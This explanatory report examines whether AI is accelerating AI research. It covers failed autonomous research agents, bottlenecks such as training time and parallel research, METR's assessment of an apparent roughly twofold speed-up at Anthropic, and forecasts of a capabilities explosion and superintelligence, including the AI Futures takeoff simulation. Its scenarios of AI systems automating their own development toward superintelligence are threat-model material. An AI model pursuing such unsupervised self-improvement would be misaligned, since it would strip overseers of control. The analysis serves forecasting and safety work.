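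Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. It had six days, including a one-day extension, $3,000 of credit for running the model, further credit for experiments on rented chips, and full access to the web. The original authors then scored the results from 1 to 6, as conference reviewers would. The personas paper got 2 ("Reject") and the data-shift paper got 1 ("Strong Reject").

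The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults on the rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments, almost entirely without help. The researchers found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents abandoned those ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The data-shift agent rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that none could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the researchers, called this "a huge leap", since a few failed attempts do not show that success is impossible.

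More money would probably not have helped, because both agents left more than half their model credit unspent. Feedback did not help much either, because the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. AI reviewers had found many of the faults that the authors later found, and the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-shift question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software for running agents. This agent had the opposite budgeting problem and used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It did find a real dataset, but its experiments were again too small and it made no new contribution. The similar result makes it less likely that one particular model or piece of software caused the failures.

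Two questions are too few to give a reliable success rate. An agent that succeeded on half of such questions would still fail both a quarter of the time. The reviewers knew an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, as they disclose. These problems matter less than they would for near misses, because both reviewers rejected the papers with confidence. The study is therefore good evidence that those models, set up in those ways, lacked research judgment on these questions, but it is little evidence of how often they would fail elsewhere or how long the weakness will last.

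Chan and colleagues cite some evidence on the other side, an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop. But workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference, and according to Kirgis and colleagues, this was one of three papers submitted. GPT-6, which is newer than the models in the study, still fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's research that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

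It is also unclear how much AI progress depends on open-ended research. A leading company might get most of its gains from improving well-defined metrics, which agents do well, while people choose the direction. If choosing the direction is a tenth of the work, progress could still become almost ten times as fast with agents doing the rest. But if the rest is only worth doing under good direction, large numbers of agents with poor judgment would mostly run unhelpful experiments.

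### Training time

Training runs of three months or more would limit a company to about four new generations of models a year if the runs could not overlap or get shorter.

Four generations a year could still be enough for an explosion. In the earlier illustration of METR's threshold, effective compute had to grow a thousandfold a year, which four generations would achieve if each brought about a 5.6-fold gain. Long training runs limit the number of generations but not the gain from each, and a much larger research workforce might find far more improvements during each three-month wait. However, the existing AI researchers would have to find them, because the better ones would still be in training.

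A company can also shorten the training runs. If software becomes 16 times as efficient, the company can keep the three-month run and train a model with 16 times the effective compute, or it can train one with four times the effective compute in a quarter of the time, about three weeks. When Forethought simulated using part of the software gains for faster training, its main conclusions still held. On this account, retraining slows the acceleration without stopping it, because the company gives up some capability in each round in exchange for more rounds.

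Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could also avoid the delay by repeatedly improving the same model in post-training instead of starting again. They add that nobody has direct evidence of how far either approach can go. Ord expects that under both approaches, rounds of improvement will eventually reach a minimum length, though progress could by then be many times faster than today.

### A limit to parallel research

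The growth equation allows for duplicated work through λ, but it sets no limit on how much adding researchers can speed up progress. If λ is 0.6, a millionfold increase in researchers speeds up progress about 4,000-fold, and an even larger increase would always speed it up further. The economist Philip Trammell thinks the lack of a limit is implausible. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he gives the example of engineers trying to speed up production at a robot factory. No matter how many of today's engineers join the team, productivity will not double in the next ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test the improvements, probably over several rounds.

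He therefore adds parallelization technology to the model, meaning whatever lets researchers divide up work, do it at the same time and combine the results, such as software that coordinates a team of AI agents. The scarcer of the two, researchers or parallelization technology, then limits useful research effort. Trammell believes researchers were usually scarcer in the past, but automation could make parallelization technology the limit instead.

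The growth equation has been tested mainly on economies whose technology improved by a few percent a year, so nobody knows whether it still works after a jump from thousands of human researchers to millions of AI researchers. Chan and colleagues based their figure for AI researchers on an estimate that OpenAI's chips can produce about 10^13 tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in the equivalent of a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by that number gives 20 million AI researchers, or anywhere from 2 million to 200 million after allowing for uncertainty in the tokens needed.

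Trammell sees two obstacles to using so many researchers at once. First, experiments contain steps that must wait for earlier ones, and more chips allow more experiments to run in parallel but do not make any single experiment faster. Second, researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results. Copies of one model also share the same biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

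AI researchers have advantages too. A new copy needs no years of education and can read its colleagues' code and experimental records immediately. Trammell expects automation to bring a large one-off improvement in coordination, and thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more varied in their thinking than human ones. The question is whether coordination would keep improving after that. He distinguishes three possibilities:

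- Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort. The usual models are then correct, and an r above 1 leads to an explosion.
- It improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology that the research is meant to improve. An explosion still happens, but takes longer.
- It improves only fast enough to sustain steady growth. Automation may raise the rate of progress, but the rate does not keep rising.

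Trammell still thinks an explosion of technology is likely after research is automated, but he argues that a historical estimate of r cannot establish this because past research teams were too small to reach the ceiling. He proposes giving larger and larger teams of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, for the same length of time and recording when additional agents stop helping. Companies could run this experiment today, although the result for a simple problem might not apply to research that is harder to divide.

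### Data and slow feedback

Models also need data to learn from. According to a forecast that Chan and colleagues cite, the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. Demonstrations by human experts will become less useful too, since people may struggle to demonstrate tasks that AI systems already do better.

Models can learn from their own attempts in mathematics and programming, but this works best where a computer can check the result quickly. In a year, researchers could run a one-minute program test more than 500,000 times in a row, but a three-week biology experiment only 17 times. A laboratory can run many experiments at once, but it has to wait for a result before using it to design the next experiment. The results are also often noisy and expensive.

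AI research falls between the two. An agent can quickly test whether a change to the training code reduces a small model's error, and learn from the result, but it has no such test of whether a research question is worth asking. Kirgis and colleagues point out that AI reviewers might provide one. If the reviewers were reliable, developers could train agents to write papers that the reviewers approve of, and the agents' research judgment might improve as quickly as their programming has. But both papers in the study were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

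A shortage of data may therefore narrow an explosion without preventing it. If AI research provides enough fast feedback, AI systems could keep getting better at improving AI while their knowledge of biology or management advanced more slowly. A forecaster who counts only general capabilities might not call that an explosion.

### Prevent, delay or cap

With chips fixed, the two bottlenecks most able to prevent an explosion are a shortage of experiment compute and a limit to parallel research. If researchers can barely substitute for compute (σ close to zero) and small experiments are a poor guide to large models, even millions of excellent AI researchers would add little. The same would be true if extra researchers stopped being useful at only a few times today's number. In either case, the initial jump from automation that many of the faster forecasts rely on would also be small.

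Human work would prevent an explosion only while enough of it remained. In one of the earlier examples, algorithms had to improve about six times as fast as before for effective compute to grow three times as fast. That is impossible while humans still do more than a sixth of the work on algorithms and can't do it any faster. Below that share, the remaining human work still limits the speed of progress, but the limit rises as automation continues. Training time also limits the speed unless each round of training brings larger gains than the last. Slow real-world experiments mostly delay progress in the fields that depend on them.

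More chips could turn some of these obstacles into delays. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress on its own at about 50 percent. It gives about 65 percent for the chip technology loop and about 80 percent for chip production. These estimates are judgments supported by qualitative arguments. The chip estimates are higher because better and more plentiful chips add to the compute available for research, which better software alone does not. But if experiments have to grow with frontier models, a company would gain from the extra chips only by using more of them for experiments instead of ever larger training runs. New chip factories also take years to build.

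METR found no clear bottleneck at Anthropic in its October 2026 assessment, but a limit that takes effect only when research effort is a hundred times larger would not be visible yet.

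## Whether AI progress has already sped up

By late 2026, AI systems were doing much of the work inside the companies that build them, and several measures of capability were rising faster than before. The public evidence for both trends is far stronger than the evidence on whether AI caused the faster rise. A company's AI systems could write nearly all its code while chips or training time still limited how fast it progressed, and capabilities could rise faster because people had invented a better training method.

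### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic reported that by May 2026 its Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into its codebase. According to Tom's Hardware, the company also said that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

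Other figures measure work closer to research. On Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76 percent of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The code for the company's real training runs probably has much less room for improvement, since engineers have already worked hard on it. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic reported all these figures itself, without an audit, days after filing to go public.

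Anthropic's broadest measure is the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", which roughly means doing the work from start to finish while people supervise. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and found that the share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. 80,000 Hours' *AI is now building AI twice as fast* also describes this rise.

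By Amdahl's law, if Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at the same pace as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). Any larger speed-up has to come from AI helping people with the other 74 percent. Anthropic's staff similarly told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

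OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. But the news site Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. The Indian Express reported that the company next aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance deep learning and alignment.

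In November 2026 OpenAI found that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, met its High threshold for AI self-improvement. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a voluntary safety policy, a model met that threshold if it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The next level, Critical, required either a superhuman AI research scientist or several months of progress fast enough to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The High threshold is about how much a model helps researchers, so a company could reach it without any measurable change in the pace of progress.

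Data on everyday work inside the companies suggest slower change. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares records from OpenAI and Google with popular forecasts. From June to October 2026, the length of real work tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than those forecasts implied. Naam attributes the gap to the tests behind the forecasts, which favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which he says has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. His findings therefore don't directly contradict what METR reported about Anthropic in November.

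### Whether capabilities are growing faster

The April 2026 study by Epoch AI used four measures of capability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- METR's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale;
- an index combining several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

For each measure, Epoch compared eight curves. The simplest was a single straight line, which represents steady progress. Another used separate lines for reasoning models and all other models. The others were a line with at most one bend, a line that steepens very gradually, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola.

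A flexible curve can fit past data well just by following the noise, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted them to the early data, measured their errors over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. It also prepared the data in four ways, such as counting only models that set a record, and its main conclusions held in all four.

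Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The pair of straight lines gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate, and the results do not show that the hyperbola fits better than the other curves.

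On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best predictions of progress. The test allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. WeirdML V2 also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in the trend would be hard to detect. The three measures on which progress did speed up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

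Epoch's study is good evidence of faster progress, but not of an AI-driven explosion. Reasoning models appeared in 2024, when AI agents were still too weak to do much research. Within a few months, developers spent more compute on each answer, trained models more heavily by trial and error, and taught them to reason before answering. People appear to have produced this speed-up with a new method, so a later speed-up could have a similar cause.

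METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR originally estimated that this horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and its estimate of the recent trend became much faster. *METR Time Horizons*, an online commentary, puts this trend at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The commentary predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error takes up a sizeable part of the compute budget and companies can no longer expand that training so quickly.

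A model's horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model at 50 percent success, but only 27 minutes at 80 percent, about the same as older models. The uncertainty range extended above 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited test data. By May 2026 an early version of Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours. METR considered its tasks unreliable beyond that point, so the horizon cannot show whether progress sped up further during 2026.

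### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from the assessment METR published on 5 November 2026. Between 12 August and 29 October, its staff examined Anthropic's training compute, measures of algorithmic efficiency, headcount, staff surveys, spending on AI agents, and test scores for unreleased models. They also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive, and some topics were left out of the interviews for the same reason.

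METR had reason to expect little change, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growing compute. A clear speed-up would probably require some other input to grow very fast. But most of the team came to think that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

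The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reads the recent trend on METR's graph as 29 points a year. The earlier trend would then have been about 15 points a year, so the last year brought roughly two years of progress at the old rate.

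The estimate has risen as more models entered the data. Anthropic publishes a system card on each new model's capabilities and safety. According to thezvi, the card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed its higher figure of 1.9 to including newer models that Anthropic had not released. These were Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training ended between July and October.

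These models provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share dates with public models, so dprkay infers that each came from the same main training run as its public counterpart. The scores within each pair differ by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate.

**Training compute.** Anthropic was using more compute, but this would make the line steeper only if compute had begun to grow faster than before. By the usual scaling laws, compute that grows by the same factor every year adds roughly the same number of points every year. METR saw the company's compute figures for many kinds of training and was confident that faster growth did not explain the steeper line.

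A single very large training run, such as the one that produced Mythos, could still distort the trend. Ord suggested that this run caused a one-off jump, and that the trend apart from it is only about 1.4 times the old one. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had already raised a similar possibility about Mythos Preview, but found no reliable compute figures to test it. The post also notes that Anthropic may tune its models more closely to its own benchmarks, which would inflate its internal scores compared with Epoch's.

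A jump alone no longer fits the data, because the later internal models kept improving quickly. dprkay redrew the graph without the smaller Sonnet models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before fits the points quite well. That would still mean progress has sped up, though by less than METR's central estimate. According to 80,000 Hours, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted.

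*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. One possible reason, besides Anthropic catching up with its rivals, is that its earlier models were less tuned to the tests than theirs were. However, almost every version of the analysis gave a result near two. The economist Karthik Tadepalli set out to challenge the analysis with public data, but was convinced by what he found.

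| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 |
| METR, AECI with newer internal models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR, other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| Ord, allowing for a jump at Mythos | About 1.4 |
| dprkay, a jump at Mythos and a steeper trend | 1.63 |
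| METR, overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

These estimates use much of the same data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The public evidence supports some speed-up at Anthropic but does not distinguish well between 1.4 and 2.

METR also says its figure could be too high, because the AECI covers tasks whose answers are easy to check and Anthropic's progress in 2023–2025 may have been unusually slow. But some growth rates had recently risen further, and the index has sometimes understated gains in real use. 80,000 Hours gives the example of mathematics, where test scores have not started rising much faster even though AI systems have begun to solve famous open problems.

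**What Anthropic redacted.** METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to state its broad conclusions and to disclose that they depended on redacted material. It acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. It also says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

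Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to KSL, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models. Its independence gives the findings more weight than a company's own claims, but outsiders still can't repeat the analysis.

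### Whether AI is the reason

METR attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI. This figure is a judgement, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed in the same year without AI. A controlled experiment would need two similar companies, one barred from using AI in its research.

A company's rate of progress can double without AI alone having doubled it. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra speed, then progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would be multiplying the pace by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7.

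Part of METR's reasoning is to rule out other explanations. Faster growth in compute does not explain the change. A burst of hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but METR doubts that any of these could have sustained it for a year. The timing offers some support, since the line steepens in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. In the interviews, several researchers said that AI had greatly sped up their area. One said people had found promising directions because they could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked.

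The timing is an imperfect fit, because a model that becomes useful in October cannot have helped much with other models finished that month. Their research and training happened earlier. dprkay also expects a fairly long delay before a new model affects progress. METR's account is consistent with such a delay, because METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and AI's share grew later.

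The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation of METR's findings in a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running collection of short posts. The industry's best scores on the ordinary Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, but almost entirely because of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up until late 2025, when they also began to rise about twice as fast. Each company's rate of improvement therefore doubled once, and Anthropic's may have doubled later simply because it adopted large-scale training for reasoning later than OpenAI did.

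This explanation would account for the size of the change, its suddenness and the smaller speed-up relative to other companies. It also has a precedent from 2024, when a new training method produced a similar change without much help from AI. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data on this kind of training and still favoured AI as the main cause as of October 2026. But its reasons are largely redacted, so outsiders have little basis for choosing between the two explanations.

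### What staff reports can and cannot show

Anthropic employees reported a twelvefold gain in productivity in informal Slack polls, double the figure from a few months before, with Mythos 5. According to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because individual gains do not add up to an equal gain for the company.

People also find such questions hard to answer. METR (2026) listed this as the most serious problem with its own survey of AI users, a method it called flawed but useful alongside other evidence. METR asked separately how much faster people worked and how much more value they produced. An engineer may finish a chart in a twelfth of the time, for example, but produce no more value if they spend the time saved on charts that nobody needs.

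Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter meaning for an earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain. Under this meaning, Anthropic would have to be equally happy with keeping its AI systems or with having staff who, without AI, did four hours of work in every hour, in everything from coding to meetings. Redwood's author thought Anthropic's models were very unlikely to be achieving this.

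A large gain for individuals is nevertheless compatible with a modest gain overall. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI would have to help researchers for total progress to double. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from training compute and better algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps its old pace, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a factor of two to three.
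2. Better algorithms require both labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, research labour must become four to nine times as productive (2² to 3²).
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. After several months, it might need to be about tenfold.

Cotra compares a tenfold gain to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes for everyone else. Having ten times as many researchers would achieve less than that.

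Her result is close to the twelvefold gain in the polls, but the match depends on the second step. If labour has a weight of one-third, roughly its share of research spending in Ho and Whitfill's estimate, the required gain is 8- to 27-fold, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The calculation is loose enough that it could match many different poll results.

If METR is right about the cause, the finding is also relevant to the dispute over experiment compute. In the earlier example where labour was a poor substitute for compute (σ = 0.5), even unlimited labour could only double research effort. That would be too little to make algorithms improve two to three times as fast, unless research effort had a larger effect on progress than economists usually assume. A doubling of overall progress through AI labour would therefore be evidence against a bottleneck that severe, provided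 Anthropic's supply of compute for experiments had not also begun to grow faster.

### What Anthropic reported about itself

Anthropic's earlier public accounts were less reliable than METR's. The company's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a staff survey about what its models could do. METR found in May that the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk, because it had a small sample, coarse answer options and poor framing, and the report had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk from the models of that time was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the risk report relied substantially on evidence outsiders could not see, including the survey and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

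In its August report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were saturating. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR read a private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

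The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but Anthropic's policy sets its threshold at a factor of two. The week METR published its findings, Cotra quoted Anthropic's stock-market filing as saying the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the later filing mentioned above, Anthropic declared the threshold crossed.

Cotra had already concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had crossed the policy's threshold. She compared the new rate with the fastest one before AI contributed much. But to cross the threshold, the new rate must also be double what the company would expect without significant help from AI, and METR's central figures imply a factor of only about 1.7. These figures are too uncertain to show that Anthropic was wrong, and the policy allows it to count acceleration it expects. In early November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic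 would publish its own analysis within weeks, including an assessment against the policy's threshold.

### Why twice as fast is not yet an explosion

At twice the old rate, two years would bring four years' worth of progress, whereas METR's definition of a threefold acceleration requires six years' worth. The comparison is inexact because METR's forecasting question uses 2018–2024 as its baseline, while its assessment of Anthropic uses March 2024 to October 2025. A threefold speedup, the top of METR's plausible range, would meet the threshold only if it applied to overall capabilities and lasted for two years, and if progress was equally fast in both baseline periods.

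Progress could also continue at the doubled rate. METR's graph shows one straight line followed by a steeper one, which is the "faster but steady" pattern described earlier. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, and according to 80,000 Hours, METR could not rule out much faster progress within six months. But a year of scores from a few related models is too little data to show that a line is curving upwards.

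Cotra's third step implies that AI must help more and more just to keep progress at double its earlier rate. If the models stopped getting better at research, progress would gradually slow down again.

METR's finding of no clear bottleneck covers only the next 12 months. METR was not confident even of that, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail.

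## What forecasters predicted, and how the predictions have fared

METR's report on Anthropic was the first serious test of forecasts of a capabilities explosion. It bears on few published forecasts, because most give a date by which AI will have some ability, such as doing all of a programmer's work. Only a handful predict how fast AI will progress, and a forecast of one kind doesn't imply the other. Someone may expect human-level AI in 2028 without expecting an explosion, or expect it in 2050 with an explosion within months.

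### A small survey about acceleration

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 18 people how likely it was that, during some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow three times as fast as it did in 2018–2024. Eight were "experts", who had done technical research in AI or had experience forecasting it. The other ten were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events of all kinds. They had finished in the top 2 percent of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency or had done very well on a public forecasting platform.

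The survey then asked for the same probability under various assumptions about what AI could do by 2027.

| Assumption | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks | Little change | Little change |
| AI beats people at open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | More likely than not | Some far more sceptical |

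RE-Bench made little difference because many participants already expected AI systems to exceed human scores on it by 2027. One added that developers would train for the test, even if unintentionally. Another pointed out that the benchmark does not measure novelty or open-ended planning, which probably matter a great deal for speeding up research.

The two medians moved close together when forecasters assumed that AI would succeed at month-long projects, and METR concluded that observing such success would resolve most of the disagreement. But nearly all the movement came from the superforecasters. The experts' median moved by only half a point, which is odd because an AI system that outperforms people at month-long research has come a long way towards automating it. Perhaps most of the experts already expected such systems, or doubted that there would be time for two years of threefold progress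 before 2029. The groups still disagreed under the last assumption in the table, so some superforecasters evidently thought that AI could replace the researchers without tripling the pace of progress.

Both groups thought that a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely, and that post-training was the part of AI development most likely to speed up. The prediction about compute fits METR's later finding that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic.

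The medians are only suggestive. With eight people, the median lies halfway between the fourth and fifth answers, so one person changing their answer can move it. On several questions, the answers differed by several orders of magnitude. Only one of the experts had a doctorate in computer science, and METR warns that the group does not represent AI experts generally. Nobody can score the main forecast before the end of 2028 unless the acceleration happens sooner. Even then, a single outcome would show little about who had judged the odds better, because both groups considered the acceleration unlikely.

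*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed AI researchers and asked them to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median researcher gave a 20 percent chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of that point, and 80 percent within thirty years. Between 225 and 339 people answered the question in each of three rounds, beginning in 2016, and the medians were the same each time.

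The agreement with the pilot's 20 percent is a coincidence, because this question is about technology in general and assumes human-level AI. The wording also affected the answers. When the survey laid out the argument that automated research would speed up technological progress more than tenfold in under five years, a majority in every round rated the argument at least about as likely as not to be right.

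### The AI Futures model

The best-known forecast of an explosion is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over coding, then AI research, and become superintelligent, all in 2027. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote it as one plausible course of events, and the writers' own median dates were later than 2027.

In December 2025 they replaced the calculations behind it with a new simulation, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). It has three stages:

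1. **Automating coding.** The simulation extends METR's time-horizon trend to the point where AI can replace a company's entire coding staff. It adjusts the trend for slower growth in compute and staff, for AI's own help with research, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon comes more easily than the last. The authors call the result an Automated Coder.
2. **Automating research taste.** Taste here means skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. This stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which has the taste of the best human researcher and makes all human researchers obsolete.
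3. **Self-improvement.** AI systems do all the research and improve until they approach the limits of intelligence. On the way they pass a milestone called Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

In the third stage, progress accelerates only if taste improves faster than good experiments become harder to find, a condition much like the one involving λ and β. Better coding helps less and less, because the company runs short of chips for experiments. The forecasters focus on taste because they expect it to drive most of an explosion, whereas Forethought's simulation starts from trends in how efficiently software uses compute.

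Only some of the simulation's inputs come from data. The rest are intuitive guesses, so each author enters his own ranges, and the simulation runs many times with values drawn from them. In some runs, superintelligence follows the Superhuman AI Researcher within months, while in others the explosion stalls until the company gets more chips.

The authors then adjust the results by judgement. Eli Lifland's runs gave a 26 percent chance that AI would go from automated coding to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 43 percent chance that it would take less than three years. He raised these to 30 and 60 percent, mainly because the simulation leaves out the automation of chip design and production. These are among the most explicit forecasts of speed that anyone has published.

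Lifland adjusted his dates the other way, moving his median from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for a shortage of data and for mistakes he hadn't found. A similar adjustment had worked well for him before. Kokotajlo had a strong intuition that automated coding was less than five years away, but he thought it was probably wrong and mostly deferred to the simulation.

The new simulation put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, mainly because the authors now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported the change in January 2026 as a delay to the "doom timeline", with superintelligence now expected in 2034. Kokotajlo said things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario.

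In August 2026 the AI Futures Project updated the forecasts again. The new dates were slightly earlier, and the group was somewhat more confident because it had improved the simulation and the evidence behind it.

### A forecast of under 4 percent

METR published its report less than three months later. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded within five days in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They took METR's figures to mean that AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. In Kokotajlo's version of the simulation, the fastest in the group, the chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7 times by November 2026 had been less than 4 percent. On these figures, real progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

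All of them now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median forecast had been about 2030. METR's report was the largest single reason for the change.

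How far the forecasts missed depends on how accurate METR's numbers are. METR's plausible range for the overall acceleration is 1.3-fold to 3-fold. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra speed at both ends, its contribution ranges from about 1.2-fold to 2.1-fold. A 1.2-fold acceleration would have been much less surprising.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to find new dates.

| Method | Date of the Superhuman AI Researcher |
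|---|---|
| Research taste keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| The trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated continues | Late 2027 |
| The research speed-up per point of the capability index keeps growing | July or December 2027 |
| Self-reported productivity gains keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming the software loop accelerates on its own | Some time in 2027 |
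| The simulation, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of the simple extrapolations leave out any further acceleration from automation, which would make the dates earlier, but self-reported productivity may be too high. The methods agree partly because they draw on the same few months of data from Anthropic, so their six similar dates are much weaker evidence than six independent forecasts would be.

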